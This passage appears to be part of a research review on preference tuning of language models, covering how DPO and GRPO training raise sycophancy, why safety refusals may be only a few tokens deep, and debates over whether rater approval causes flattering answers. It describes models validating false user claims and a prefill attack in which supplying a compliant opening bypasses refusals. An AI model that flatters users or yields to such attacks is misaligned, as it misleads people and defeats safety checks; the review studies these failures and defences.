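*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used GRPO to train 40 versions of a model, 20 that emphasised a particular value and 20 that suppressed one. It scored their answers from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). A neutral version scored 2.61. Nineteen of the 20 versions that emphasised a value scored higher, and all 20 that suppressed one scored lower. Most of the individual differences were within the margin of error, but an unusual score for the neutral version couldn't explain why the two groups differed from it in opposite directions.

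DPO can make a model more sycophantic, but it also improves the model's abilities, so developers can't avoid the problem simply by leaving it out. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tries to separate the two effects in Olmo 3 7B. A lower learning rate reduced sycophancy but made the model learn less from the preference pairs. The paper's method, reliance shaping, works on the model's internal representation of sycophancy during DPO. The best version kept sycophancy at its post-SFT level and retained nearly all the gains in ability.

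### How deep the change goes

Preference tuning can improve a model's behavior without removing its ability to behave badly. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied models that DPO had made less toxic. DPO left the neurons that promote toxic words in place and made small changes elsewhere that reduced their activity. If toxic features survive in this way, later training or an unusual prompt might reactivate them.

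*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that these neurons explain only part of the effect. Setting the toxic neurons in pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must involve other parts of the network. This doesn't show that DPO removes the toxic features.

Refusals can be shallow in another sense. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An example with invented numbers shows why DPO allows this. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 20% of the time and with compliance 80% of the time, and training changes these figures to 99% and 1%. The refusal's log-probability rises by 1.6 and the compliant answer's falls by 4.4. With β =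 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.44, even if the probability of every later token stays the same. An attacker who can supply the first words of a compliant answer then bypasses most of what the model learned. The paper suggests limiting changes to the probabilities of these early tokens when developers fine-tune the model again.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to extend the effect further into the answer by running DPO in stages. Across three models, this suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also better resisted attacks that supplied the answer's opening words. But a good assistant also has to answer harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

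*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a model's existing ability to detect harm by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at this marker distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than its state at the last word it wrote, and the distinction gets sharper as the answer continues. So even after the model has failed to refuse, its internal state contains information that could be used to stop a harmful answer.

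Training can also weaken refusals directly, as when DPO on pairs of similar answers made chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests.

### Approval, truth and what is good for people

Preference labels record what raters approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that are false or bad for them. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and user ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Blank and colleagues, show how training can magnify such a bias. If labels tend to favour answers that match the user's view, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly in general, and the policy then learns to agree with users to earn more reward.

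Yang and colleagues reply that human preferences are blamed too much, since most sycophancy is present before preference tuning begins. They hold developers' choice of training data more responsible. But preference-tuned language models wrote much of the SFT data, so raters' approval could still have contributed to the sycophancy indirectly. As a preliminary check, the team used its internal measure to score a dataset of human preferences from online forums. That dataset was less sycophantic than either the SFT data or the preference data, which is weak evidence against this possibility.

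The preference data for Olmo 3 provide more direct evidence. Blank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for agreement with the user's position, and it found this about as often in the preferred answers (5.9%) as in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true claims. The labels therefore favoured truth over agreement, yet DPO still made the model more sycophantic. This means that raters' approval can't be the whole explanation, and that developers can't rely on accurate labels to prevent sycophancy.

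Another reply is to judge answers by a written standard. Askell and colleagues say that helpfulness doesn't mean pleasing the user and should include concern for the user's long-term wellbeing. They also count excessive caution as a real drawback, so a refusal isn't automatically the safe choice. Bai and colleagues point out that people can read a short list of principles but can't grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of private labels. Somebody still has to choose the principles, though, and Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs ad hoc and that a wider group should revise them.

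A model also has to apply the standard, and earlier training on people's approval may affect its judgements. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples with the preference model from Claude's RLHF than when they used a language model instructed to look for the specific misconduct. They think the preference model's scores were a poor guide to appropriate behaviour in those scenarios.

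For factual questions, developers can give annotators a search engine or compare answers with a known solution. Personal advice has no such check. Even the tests of sycophancy depend partly on approval, since part of the advice test uses the verdict of other Reddit users as the standard for whether a person behaved badly.
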